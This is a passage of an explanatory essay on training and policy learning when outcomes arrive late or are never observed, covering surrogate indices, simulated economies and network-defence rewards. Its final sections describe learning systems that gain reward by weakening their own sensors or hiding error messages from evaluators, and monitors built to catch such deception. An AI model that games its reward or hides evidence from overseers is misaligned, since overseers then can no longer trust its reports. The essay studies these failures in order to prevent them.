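In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in existing text and then sees the correct one. It can learn at most around 16 bits from each prediction, the amount needed to pick one token out of about 100,000. Ord estimates that this amount falls to about 3 bits for most of training, because the model can already guess much of what comes next. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model receives at most 1 bit per attempt. If an attempt takes more than 10,000 tokens, as in the training of early reasoning models, that is less than 0.0001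 bits per token. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt uses a million tokens, so the model receives less than one bit per million tokens. He concludes that on such tasks reinforcement learning provides something like a millionth as much information for the same computation.

A pass-or-fail result provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time, because more predictable results carry less information. At a 90 percent success rate, an attempt yields about 0.47 bits on average. An attempt at the 50-step chain, which succeeds once in 194 tries, yields about 0.05.

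Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either stage. A reward that scores partial success could contain more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The bits also differ in value, because whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to doing it, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment seldom is. He grants that this difference may make his argument much weaker than it first appears. His best guess about why reinforcement learning has still worked so well is that it teaches narrow skills in depth and broad ones poorly.

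I think computation is the wrong measure of the burden of waiting when results take years. In the growth example, suppose one of the two policies is better by exactly 0.1 points, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Five years of results from 200 countries would then provide less than a tenth of a bit of information about which is better, and faster computers would not increase that amount.

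### Getting more out of late results

Researchers have several ways to reduce these costs, and most of them work by making success less rare or feedback less late.

A curriculum starts with short tasks and lengthens them as the model improves. When Motwani and colleagues trained their model on single problems first and worked up to chains of five, its accuracy on five-problem chains rose from 3.6 to 9.8 percent. In their mathematical model, the batch size needed then grows only in proportion to the length of the chain, because the model being trained has nearly mastered the earlier steps before training adds the next one. Rewarding each step separately has the same effect on batch size.

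In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning research papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for ordinary reinforcement learning. They stopped attempts at a time limit, had a model grade the unfinished code against a rubric, and increased the limit in stages. This raised the agent's score on PaperBench, a test of such reproductions, by 6.7 points to 62.6.

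A value function shortens the wait by estimating how much reward will follow from the current situation, so a chess program can learn from a move that worsens its position without playing to the end. The usual method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts each estimate towards the one made a step later, so errors can pass from step to step and accumulate. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) gave standard methods up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. No method solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Performance improved when the researchers adjusted each estimate towards one made many steps later, which gives errors fewer steps over which to accumulate. It also improved when they split the agent into one part that chose intermediate goals and another that worked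 out how to reach them.

Another common remedy is to give partial credit for individual steps. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks and found that the field mostly responds to uninformative final results in this way. They warn that the training and evaluation signals may rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, in which case the evaluation would not reveal the mistake.

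More recent evidence suggests that the final result alone can be enough. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculated how often a group of attempts contains the mix of successes and failures that the model needs to learn anything. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *n* attempts does so with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds on 5 percent of its attempts at a hard task has a 34 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts and an 81 percent chance in 32. The researchers therefore ran 32 attempts at each task and rewarded only complete success. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday applications, their 14-billion-parameter model improved from 32.4 to 83.2 percent. The same approach raised a smaller model from 31.3 to 47.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, although many of that benchmark's tests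 are faulty.

Using 8 attempts instead of 32 lowered the AppWorld score by 16.4 points, while adding partial credit lowered it by 1.8. Each comparison is based on one training run, so the smaller difference could be due to chance. The results are still evidence against the view that long tasks always need a reward for every step.

### Episodes that nobody can rerun

These agents' tasks involve many steps but take little time, and a computer can restart them at will. Pu and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks in each of 90 training steps, or 259,200 attempts in total. Testing that many five-year policies, one at a time in each of 200 countries, would take about 6,500 years. None of those policies could be retried from the same starting point, because a country can't be returned to an earlier year.

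Restarting also helps with credit assignment. Zhang shows that one can estimate an action's effect without bias by restoring the exact situation before it, trying both the action and an alternative, and comparing the average results. Without this comparison, it may be impossible to tell from records even whether an action helped or did harm.

To see why, suppose that a finance ministry decides each year whether to cut taxes, using private information that nobody records. It cuts them half the time, and growth meets its target every year. Tax cuts may always work, and leaving taxes alone would have failed in the years when the ministry cut them. Or leaving taxes alone could always work, and a cut would have failed in the other years. Tax cuts help on average in the first case and do harm in the second, but both cases fit the records perfectly, so more records of the same kind would not show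 which is true.

The remedies for long tasks also work much less well here. A curriculum needs short tasks that teach the right skills for long ones, but a one-year trial of an economic policy favours spending that gives a quick boost over schooling whose benefits take twenty years to appear. A rubric can give credit for half-finished code, but it has less to score in a half-built metro line, which carries no passengers. Intermediate goals help only if someone knows that reaching them leads to the true outcome. A value function needs at least some completed episodes to correct its errors. Past episodes can supply these, but their records may be missing information, as the ministry's are.

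People learn from long projects that they undertake only once. An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site gives the example of an entrepreneur who has founded several companies. She learned very little from the single bit of whether the last one succeeded, and much more from what she observed along the way. The essay leaves open what the machine learning equivalent would be.

For now, that leaves simulations and early measurements, which make feedback faster by replacing the true outcome with a proxy.

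## Economic policy: early indicators and simulated economies

A government that tries out a job-training programme may care most about how many participants will be in work nine years later, but it has to decide much sooner whether to keep paying for it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use other people's histories to estimate how much an early difference between participants and non-participants matters later. This is better than comparing the two groups after a few months and assuming that the difference will last. A simulated economy is a more ambitious substitute for waiting, because a planner can use it to try policies that no country has adopted.

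### The surrogate index

A surrogate is a proxy that one measures early and uses to predict a later outcome. The surrogate index combines several surrogates into one prediction. For someone with early measures S and background characteristics X, such as age and past employment, the index is the average late outcome Y among people with the same values:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

This method estimates a programme's effect from two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that records who received the treatment and their early outcomes, but has not run long enough to record the late outcome. The second contains both early and late outcomes for a group of people, and need not include who received any treatment. The calculation has three steps.

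1. In the second dataset, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and background characteristics.
2. Use the model to predict the late outcome of everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

Suppose that in older records, each extra three months of work during the first 18 months predicts an employment rate 4 percentage points higher in year nine. If participants in a new programme work six weeks more than the control group over the same period, which is half of three months, the index gives an estimated effect of 4 × 0.5 = 2 percentage points in year nine.

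This estimate is right if three assumptions hold. The first, unconfoundedness, requires that among people with the same background, those who receive the treatment would have done as well without it as the others. Random assignment guarantees this. The second, surrogacy, requires the early measures to capture every route by which the treatment affects the late outcome. Formally, among people with the same S and X, the late outcome must be independent of the treatment. The third, comparability, requires people with the same S and X to have the same distribution of late outcomes in both datasets.

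Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets cannot be used to test the surrogacy and comparability assumptions jointly, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome. The argument for these assumptions has to come from knowledge of the programme.

Surrogacy can fail if the programme also awards a welding certificate that nobody in the older records has. Suppose the certificate makes no difference in the first 18 months but raises employment in year nine by 3 points. The true effect is then 5 points, but the index still gives 2. If the welding classes also take up time, so that participants work half a quarter *less* than the control group early on, the index gives −2 points when the true effect is +1, and a government that relied on the index would cancel a programme that works.

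Adding the certificate to the early measures would solve this problem only if the older records include people who hold one, because otherwise the model cannot estimate the certificate's value. The index is therefore least reliable for programmes that do something new.

### A test on job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. A randomised trial had assigned people to the programme or to a control group, and employment records covered them for 36 quarters, or nine years. The researchers set aside the late outcomes of the 5,445 participants in Riverside and tried to recover the programme's effect there. They built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who had been in the programme.

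The outcome was the share of the 36 quarters in which a person had work. The programme raised it by 6.4 percentage points in Riverside, with a standard error of 1.2.

| Quarters of early data | Estimate if the early difference lasts | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
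| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the simple comparison gave almost twice the actual long-run effect, because the programme's effect faded over the years. The index allowed for this, since early jobs in the other three places had not always lasted either. It came within 0.3 points of the actual effect, seven and a half years early. It estimated an earnings gain of $239 per quarter, close to the actual $249. The paper also reports a 35 percent reduction in standard errors for employment, because the index leaves out later fluctuations unrelated to the programme.

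The test was easier than predicting employment in year nine alone, because the outcome averages all 36 quarters, including the six the index had already used. Those six account for about 2 of the 6.4 points (11.7 × 6/36). Over the remaining 30 quarters, the actual effect averaged about 5.3 points and the index implied about 5.0, which is still close.

A bigger concern is that the researchers could tell six quarters were enough only because they already knew the answer. Someone who stopped at three quarters would have reported 4.2 points and could not have told from the two datasets that this was too low. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that lists which early measures have matched late outcomes across several studies, and they offer GAIN as one entry.

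The late outcomes also made it possible to check the assumptions directly. Surrogacy held up fairly well. Among Riverside participants with the same background and first quarter, those in the programme later did 5.2 points better than the control group, but comparing people with the same first six quarters reduced this difference to 0.4 points. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same background and first six quarters, a gap too large to put down to chance.

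The estimate was still nearly right, and the paper's error formula helps explain why. If everyone in Riverside does worse than predicted by the same amount, subtracting the control group's average from the treatment group's removes the shortfall. The shortfall causes an error only if it varies with the early results that the programme changes.

Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data are compatible with any long-run effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so the data alone cannot show whether the programme helped or did harm.

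### When acting on a good predictor backfires

The best-known example of a failed surrogate comes from medicine. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous loss of rhythm. So drugs that suppressed the extra beats looked likely to save lives.

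A small trial of one such drug, lorcainide, should have raised doubts. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, 2 of the 24 patients examined on the drug in the sixth week had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on a placebo. But by then, 9 of the 48 patients who had started on the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective treatment for irregular rhythms and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

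The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, measured survival. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 heart-attack patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The organisers stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of 10 months, because those on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended, but *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that they also provoked fatal rhythm disturbances.

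The drugs' effect on survival bypassed the surrogate, as the welding certificate's effect on employment did, but this effect was harmful. A system rewarded for reducing extra beats would have learned to prescribe the drugs, and more data on extra beats would not have corrected it. The trial revealed the harm within months because it assigned the drugs at random and counted deaths.

A surrogate can mislead even when the treatment affects late results only through the early ones. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unrecorded may affect both, as when motivated people find jobs quickly and also keep them. If motivation accounts for 3 of the 4 points that each early quarter of work predicts, a programme that adds half a quarter of work without changing motivation will raise later employment by 0.5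 points rather than the predicted 2.

The error can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. For example, a change to a website can increase engagement in the short term but drive users away in the long term. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to some cases with unrecorded causes, but requires its own assumptions.

These dangers grow when a learning system searches for whatever scores best. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks without creating interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index will probably reduce the error, because clickbait is less likely to raise both measures.

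A job programme has a similar loophole. If the index counts only the first six quarters, a system could score highly by paying firms to employ participants for exactly 18 months. Anyone who uses an index as a reward should ask how each early measure could be raised without helping participants later, and add measures that would detect this. They should also follow some participants, and a randomly chosen control group, until the late outcome can be measured, and re-estimate the index as results arrive.

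### Learning from surrogates in business

Companies that run websites have the same difficulty on a shorter timescale. Athey and colleagues quote a report from the industry that most of its experiments last two weeks or less, although companies want to know the long-term effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes a simple solution called an autosurrogate. Practitioners multiply the short-run effect on a measure by a conversion factor to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure. If 40 percent of a typical first-week increase in visits lasts, they estimate that a change that raises first-week visits by 5 percent will produce a lasting increase of 2 percent.

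*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) learns a rule for choosing which customers to target, using as its objective a surrogate index, which weights early results by what they predict. The researchers then waited for the true outcome, revenue over 18 months. From the second month onwards, the effect estimated from the index was indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue. The rule trained on the index detectably improved on existing practice, while rules trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not.

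The method suits business because a company can check an index against real revenue after a year and a half, correct it, and try again on new customers. A labour ministry that has to wait nine years for each check gets about eleven in a century, and the labour market will have changed between them.

### The AI Economist

A surrogate index needs past cases that resemble the new one. For a tax system that no country has tried, researchers can instead build an artificial economy and use a program to test tax policies in it. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) did this in *The AI Economist*, using reinforcement learning for both the taxpayers and the government.

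Their economy is a small two-dimensional world in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. Some agents earn more from each house because they are more skilled. An agent's utility, or satisfaction, is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L,

where C is the number of coins it owns, L is the labour it has done, and η > 0 sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. Its reward at each step is the change in u. Unskilled agents learned to gather materials and sell them, while skilled ones learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed these roles.

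The government, or planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The planner can see their trades but not their skills. Its reward is the change in social welfare, defined either as productivity multiplied by equality or as an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes.

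Training the agents and the planner together is unstable, because each change in taxes changes which behaviour is best for the agents. The researchers therefore phased in the cost of labour and then the taxes. They also exposed the agents to highly random tax rates at first, so that the agents could respond sensibly to a wide range of taxes by the time the planner began to learn.

A formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez derives optimal tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, a measure of how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. A simplified economy that satisfied the formula's assumptions provided a test with a known answer, and the planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula. In the larger economy, the planner did better than the formula.

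| Agents | Gain in equality × productivity over Saez | Gain in weighted utility over Saez |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

These figures are for one of the two world layouts the researchers tried. They gave the Saez formula an advantage by searching for the elasticity that made it perform best. That value was around 3, whereas an ordinary statistical estimate from the simulation would have been about 0.87.

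Zheng and colleagues attribute the planner's advantage mainly to trade. The formula assumes that each person responds to taxes independently, but in the simulation, when the most skilled builder was taxed more, it bought less wood and stone, which reduced the income of the poorest agents. Some agents also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years, but the planner still did well.

The learned taxes did less well in tests with people. An earlier paper on the system (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) had reported a 16 percent gain over Saez in equality and productivity among simulated agents. When people recruited online played the game for money, the learned taxes only about matched Saez in balancing equality and productivity, although they did better on weighted utility. The designers set the game's rules in both cases, so the lost gain suggests that the agents did not behave quite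 like people. The experiment did not test how far the game differs from a real economy.

In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review this kind of work and find the learned taxes implausible. The rates exceeded 50 percent at every income and reached 80 percent on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Zheng and colleagues themselves write that their results are not ready to be used as real-world policy.

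A later study from the project, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), added real data and modelled the trade-off between public health and employment during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the simulation reproduced the strict early restrictions that governments gradually relaxed. Its developers still call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse using its policies in practice.

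### Choosing the weights

A simulator can estimate how much income a country would give up for more equality, but not whether the trade is worthwhile. Suppose policy A yields productivity of 100 and equality of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and policy B yields 80 and 0.7. If welfare is productivity times equality, B scores higher, 56 to 50. If welfare is productivity times the square root of equality, A scores higher, about 71 to 67. Welfare rises with productivity and equality under either formula, and even a perfect simulation could not show which formula to use, because it would produce the same four numbers either way.

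The choice of score also mattered in the AI Economist. On weighted utility, the Saez taxes always beat a simplified version of US federal taxes. On equality times productivity, the US taxes often did better, especially with ten agents. Someone who saw only one of the two scores could have concluded that the simulation results settled which tax system was better.

Researchers can ask the people affected to choose between the results instead of fixing such weights. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using a four-player investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent. A rule then determined how much of the fund each player got back.

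The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played earlier games. They modelled each simulated player's vote using how much it had received relative to its starting coins, the measure that had best predicted people's votes. A reinforcement learning system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again for money.

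| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back their own contribution plus its growth | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Rules set by trained human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule was similar to the third rival in the table. It mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, which favoured those who started with little. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. At the highest level of inequality, it had no reliable advantage over this rival and received 47.4 percent of the votes.

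Voting shifts the value judgement to deciding who votes and how to count the votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority rule can favour most people at the expense of a minority, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, as many countries do in law. Since votes depended largely on players' own payouts, they may also be better evidence of who gained than of what people considered fair.

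The players were in a good position to judge because they had just played under both rules. Voters cannot judge a pension reform this way if its effects take thirty years to appear. They can say how they would weigh pensions against wages, but someone else has to forecast how the reform would affect either.

### Language models as citizens

Zheng and colleagues' agents maximised their own utility, which people often do not do. Koster and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training a second rule on simulated players that maximised their own returns, and 57.2 percent of people preferred the first rule, which was trained on imitations of human play. When players started with unequal numbers of coins, the second rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. The two rules did about equally well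 when all players started with the same number of coins.

Language models offer another way to make simulated citizens more like people. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each worker is a language model with an invented biography. It is given its pre-tax income and chooses how much to work. Its utility depends partly on what it can buy and on its satisfaction, which a language model judges. The planner, also a language model, proposes changes to the tax rates in the US federal brackets and learns from the results.

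*TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model to set taxes, and reports the best social outcome of the four systems it tested, including the Saez formula. Its simulation aims to imitate real economies more closely than older rule-based simulations do. Beating the Saez formula there shows that the planner can adapt to simulated citizens, but not whether real citizens would react the same way.

A realistic biography is weak evidence that a simulated person will respond to a policy as a real person would. A language model may write a convincing account of why a nurse would work less after a tax rise and still be badly wrong about how many hours she would give up. A better test would simulate a real tax change and compare the predicted response with what people did. The change should be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the results.

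*Economic World Model* (2026) proposes two kinds of test for simulated economies as a whole. One compares forecasts with how real economies developed. The other introduces a shock or policy change and checks whether the effects spread in economically plausible ways. Passing the first is not enough, because past records can fit opposite accounts of a policy's effects, as the finance ministry's records did. The second tests those effects directly, but it relies on economists' views of what is plausible, so a model that shares their mistakes would pass.

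*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) uses economists' existing models as the training environment for a language model. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models derive an economy's behaviour from the decisions of households and firms. The researchers checked the simulators on ten cases. In one, annual inflation fell from 7.3 to 5.5 percent in the quarter after a shock to the interest rate. These checks show that the software behaves as intended, but not that a real economy would respond the same way. The paper's main tables on policy learning have not been filled in, so it does not yet show whether the training helps.

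### The Lucas critique

Suppose a government surprises car buyers with a discount during a recession, and sales jump. An adviser who studies the figures might recommend a discount in every recession. But once people expect discounts, they will put off buying a car when a recession seems near, and sales may fall just when the government wants them to rise.

The economist Robert Lucas made this a general objection to policy advice based on past data in 1976. His argument has three premises.

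1. People decide how much to work, save and spend partly on the basis of the policies they expect.
2. Patterns in past data therefore depend on what people expected at the time.
3. A new policy changes what people expect once they understand it.

A pattern from past data may therefore break down when a government acts on it. This applies to surrogate indices as well as to forecasts of whole economies. If employers learned that a national programme counted participants' first six quarters in work, they might offer more 18-month jobs, and early work would then predict less about later work.

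One reply is that small changes are safe. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) estimates the effects of different interest-rate paths from past data and accepts that the critique applies to its method. It also cites earlier economists who argue that the public will take a long time to notice a small enough change. This reply is reasonable for a single central bank decision but less helpful for learning a policy, because small changes usually have small effects, and detecting a gain of 0.1 points in growth could take centuries. Repeated small changes in the same direction would also add up to a large one, which people would eventually notice.

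Economists more often respond by modelling the decisions themselves. *Economic World Model* recounts that the critique motivated the DSGE models. These models assume that people's tastes and firms' technology stay the same when policy changes, so economists can work out how people and firms would respond to a policy that nobody has tried. This meets the objection if the model describes tastes and decisions correctly. If it doesn't, the model will still give precise answers, but they may be wrong.

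Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", since its agents adapt to every new tax. Past patterns don't constrain the agents, which even find unanticipated ways to avoid taxes. But their behaviour is evidence of how a government's own citizens would adapt only if they resemble those citizens. Tacchetti and colleagues make the same point when they write that such results are only as valid as the model is plausible and fits the data.

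Models that imitate real people are also subject to the critique, because they learn from people who lived under the old rules. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a paradox. Designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but they cannot build the model until people have lived under the rule. Language models have a similar weakness. They are trained on text about many policies, but that text describes how people responded to policies that existed.

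The most direct response is to keep collecting new data. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a version of the investment game in which researchers began with a random rule, recorded how people played and voted, and trained simulated players to imitate them. They used the simulated players to find a better rule, tested it on new people, and repeated the process. After about seven rounds, the learned rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

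Each game in Koster and colleagues' original study took 20 to 30 minutes. If each round instead tested a policy that takes five years to show its effects, seven rounds would take 35 years. A finance ministry could shorten the rounds by updating its simulator with responses that appear within months, such as changes in working hours after a tax rise. But it would then depend on early measures again, and would need reason to think they predict what people do once they have had years to adjust.

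## Network security: outcomes that nobody observes

In network security, part of the result may never be discovered, unlike economic results, which arrive late but are eventually published. After a year without alarms, a company that has had an intruder since January can have the same records as one that has had none, so any reward calculated from those records would also be the same.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates intrusions for its clients and publishes yearly figures on how long they went unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, and an organisation that kept logs for the standard 90 days would have had no record of how they got in. Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 percent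 of cases and learned of it from somebody else in the rest.

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so they leave out undetected intrusions, which matter most here. Even the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days is ambiguous. Mandiant attributes it largely to intruders staying longer on network edge devices, which typically lack monitoring, but the median would also rise if defenders became better at finding old intrusions they used to miss.

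### A reward that favours weaker sensors

Suppose a defender loses one point for each intrusion its sensors detect. The current defence lets in ten intrusions a year and detects 60 percent of them. A better one would let in eight and detect 90 percent. A third option is to keep the current defence and weaken its sensors until they detect 30 percent.

| Defence | Intrusions | Share detected | Reward | Undetected intrusions |
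|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 60% | −6 | 4 |
| Better | 8 | 90% | −7.2 | 0.8 |
| Current, with weakened sensors | 10 | 30% | −3 | 7 |

Weakening the sensors gets the highest reward and the better defence gets the lowest, which is the reverse of the right order. The reward is minus the number of intrusions times the share detected, so a defender can raise it by lowering either number. At a detection rate of 90 percent, the better defence would have to let in fewer than 6.7 intrusions to beat the current one. A learning system can learn to weaken its sensors without intending to, because if it happens to turn off a noisy alarm during training, its score goes up and it becomes more likely to do so again.

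Reversing the sign causes a different problem. A defender that earned a point for each detected intrusion would have a reason to keep its sensors working, but it could also earn 12 points by letting in 20 intruders and detecting 60 percent of them.

If the designer knew the detection rates, dividing the detected counts by them would give the true numbers of intrusions: 6/0.6 = 10, 7.2/0.9 = 8 and 3/0.3 = 10. Taking off an extra point for each undetected intrusion would then give scores of −14, −8.8 and −17, which are in the right order. But the designer would need another source for the detection rates, because the sensors don't record the intrusions they miss.

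### Learning from people who see only part of the work

A person who judges a defence by its reports has the same difficulty as a program that counts alarms. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when a system learns from evaluators who see only part of what it did. In their model the system sees everything, while the evaluator sees only some observations *o*, such as a log. The evaluator has beliefs B(s | o) about which course of events *s* produced the log, and judges it by its expected value,

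Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where G(s) is the true value of *s* and the sum runs over every possible course of events. When comparing two logs, the evaluator usually prefers the one with the higher expected value, and does so more reliably the larger the difference. Standard training from human feedback treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. It therefore trains the system to make its work look as good as possible.

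Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both compared with the strategy that is actually best. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the system's work by more on average than they would the best strategy's, and the system's work looks better to them. In overjustification, they underestimate the work by less, but its true value is lower because the system has spent effort on making a good impression.

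They prove that if the best-looking strategy isn't truly the best, and the truly best one isn't the best-looking, then the best-looking strategy must show at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. For any strategy, apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The best-looking strategy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger than the truly best strategy's, or its average underestimate smaller.

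Suppose that the true value of a defence is minus the number of intrusions, and that its evaluator assumes the network is safe when no alerts appear. The better defence has a true value of −8 and an apparent value of −7.2, so the evaluator overestimates it by 0.8. Weakening the sensors lowers the true value to −10 but raises the apparent value to −3, an overestimate of 7. This is deceptive inflation because both the overestimate and the apparent value increase. An evaluator who never trusts an absence of alerts encourages overjustification instead. The defender might run constant scans that slow down everyone's work to show that the network is clean.

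Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated evaluators and an agent that installs software. If a log didn't mention one of the programs, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent had skipped it or had tried, failed and hidden the error messages. Agents trained on feedback from trusting evaluators learned to hide errors. In a second example, a successful installation left no message, and agents trained on feedback from suspicious evaluators learned to produce long logs that the evaluators would have preferred not to see.

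### When feedback still reveals the true reward

Modelling evaluators' beliefs can sometimes correct for what they cannot see, and Lang and colleagues show when. Suppose an evaluator thinks a silent week has an 80 percent chance of being safe and a 20 percent chance of hiding a breach, and values it at −2. This fits a value of 0 for safe weeks and −10 for breached ones, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2. But it fits −3 and +2 equally well, and a system that learned those values would seek out breaches. More judgements of silent weeks would not show which pair is right. But if the evaluator also judges weeks in which investigators confirmed a breach, those judgements give the value of a breached week, from which the value of a safe week can be calculated.

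In general, feedback determines the true values, up to a constant that doesn't affect which strategy is best, if no two reward functions that differ by more than such a constant would lead the evaluator to make the same choices. Formally, let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward function into the total value of each course of events, and B the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs. The condition is then

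ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

This means that any change to the rewards that alters the true values also alters at least one expected value. When the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best strategy in three of four test cases where standard training failed. In the fourth, feedback could not determine the values. Feedback also could not determine them in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

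The researchers knew the beliefs exactly because they had programmed the evaluators. Real people's beliefs vary, and nobody thinks about every possible course of events on a network. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore assumes that people judge a smaller set of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. It also shows that an inexact model of beliefs is enough if it can represent every set of values and judgements compatible with the true model, and if its own version of the condition above holds. The paper suggests building such models from large pretrained AI models, but it is theoretical and does not test this.

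Network defence also breaks an assumption behind these results, which is that the system observes everything and only the evaluator has incomplete information. A real defender can't observe which machines an intruder controls either, so learning exactly how much people dislike breaches would not reveal whether one has happened.

### Giving the evaluator more to see

Another response is to improve what the evaluator sees, or at least to stop the system from making it worse. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an action as interfering if it leaves the person's observations less informative than some other available action would. By this standard, an evaluator can object to the system weakening a sensor without knowing whether an intrusion took place.

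Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of what an agent did and point out deception. A fixed verifier checks each claim against the record. The monitor gains *c* points for a correct accusation, gets 0 for correctly reporting no deception, and loses *c* points for any other claim. The agent is penalized when an accusation is correct. They prove that honesty is the agent's best strategy if the penalty is larger than what the agent gains by deceiving and the verifier's expected score for every possible claim is less than *c*/2 away from the correct one. A correct claim should score at least *c* more than a wrong one, so errors smaller than *c*/2 on each cannot make the wrong claim score higher on average.

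In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method raised success without deception over the strongest rival methods by 15.3 percent on a search task and 39.8 percent on a shopping task. It still helped when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

The method works only if the record contains evidence of the deception. An agent's own commands usually leave such evidence, so a monitor could catch a defender that turns off its alarms. The monitor could not find an intruder on a device that keeps no logs. Splitting the work into checks of single log files has the same limit, because it helps people read more of the record but adds no evidence to it.

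### Training where the truth is known

Researchers mostly avoid the problem by training defenders in simulated networks. Like a simulated economy, a simulated network can be run repeatedly, and the simulator always tracks which machines the attacker controls. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the CAGE challenges, public competitions in which a "blue" agent defends a network against scripted "red" attackers. The challenges run on CybORG, an open-source simulator.

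The simulator's record of the network's true state helps only if the reward uses it. *CybORG++* (2024) lists faults in the second challenge, including a reward that responded reliably only to certain kinds of intrusion and observations that sometimes omitted intrusions. An average score can also hide rare but severe failures. In the first challenge, a compromised operational server cost 10 points per step. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winning agent averaged −8.09 over 100 steps against the hardest attacker, and concludes that on average the server is never compromised. But an agent that lost the server for 16 steps in one episode out of twenty could have the same average.

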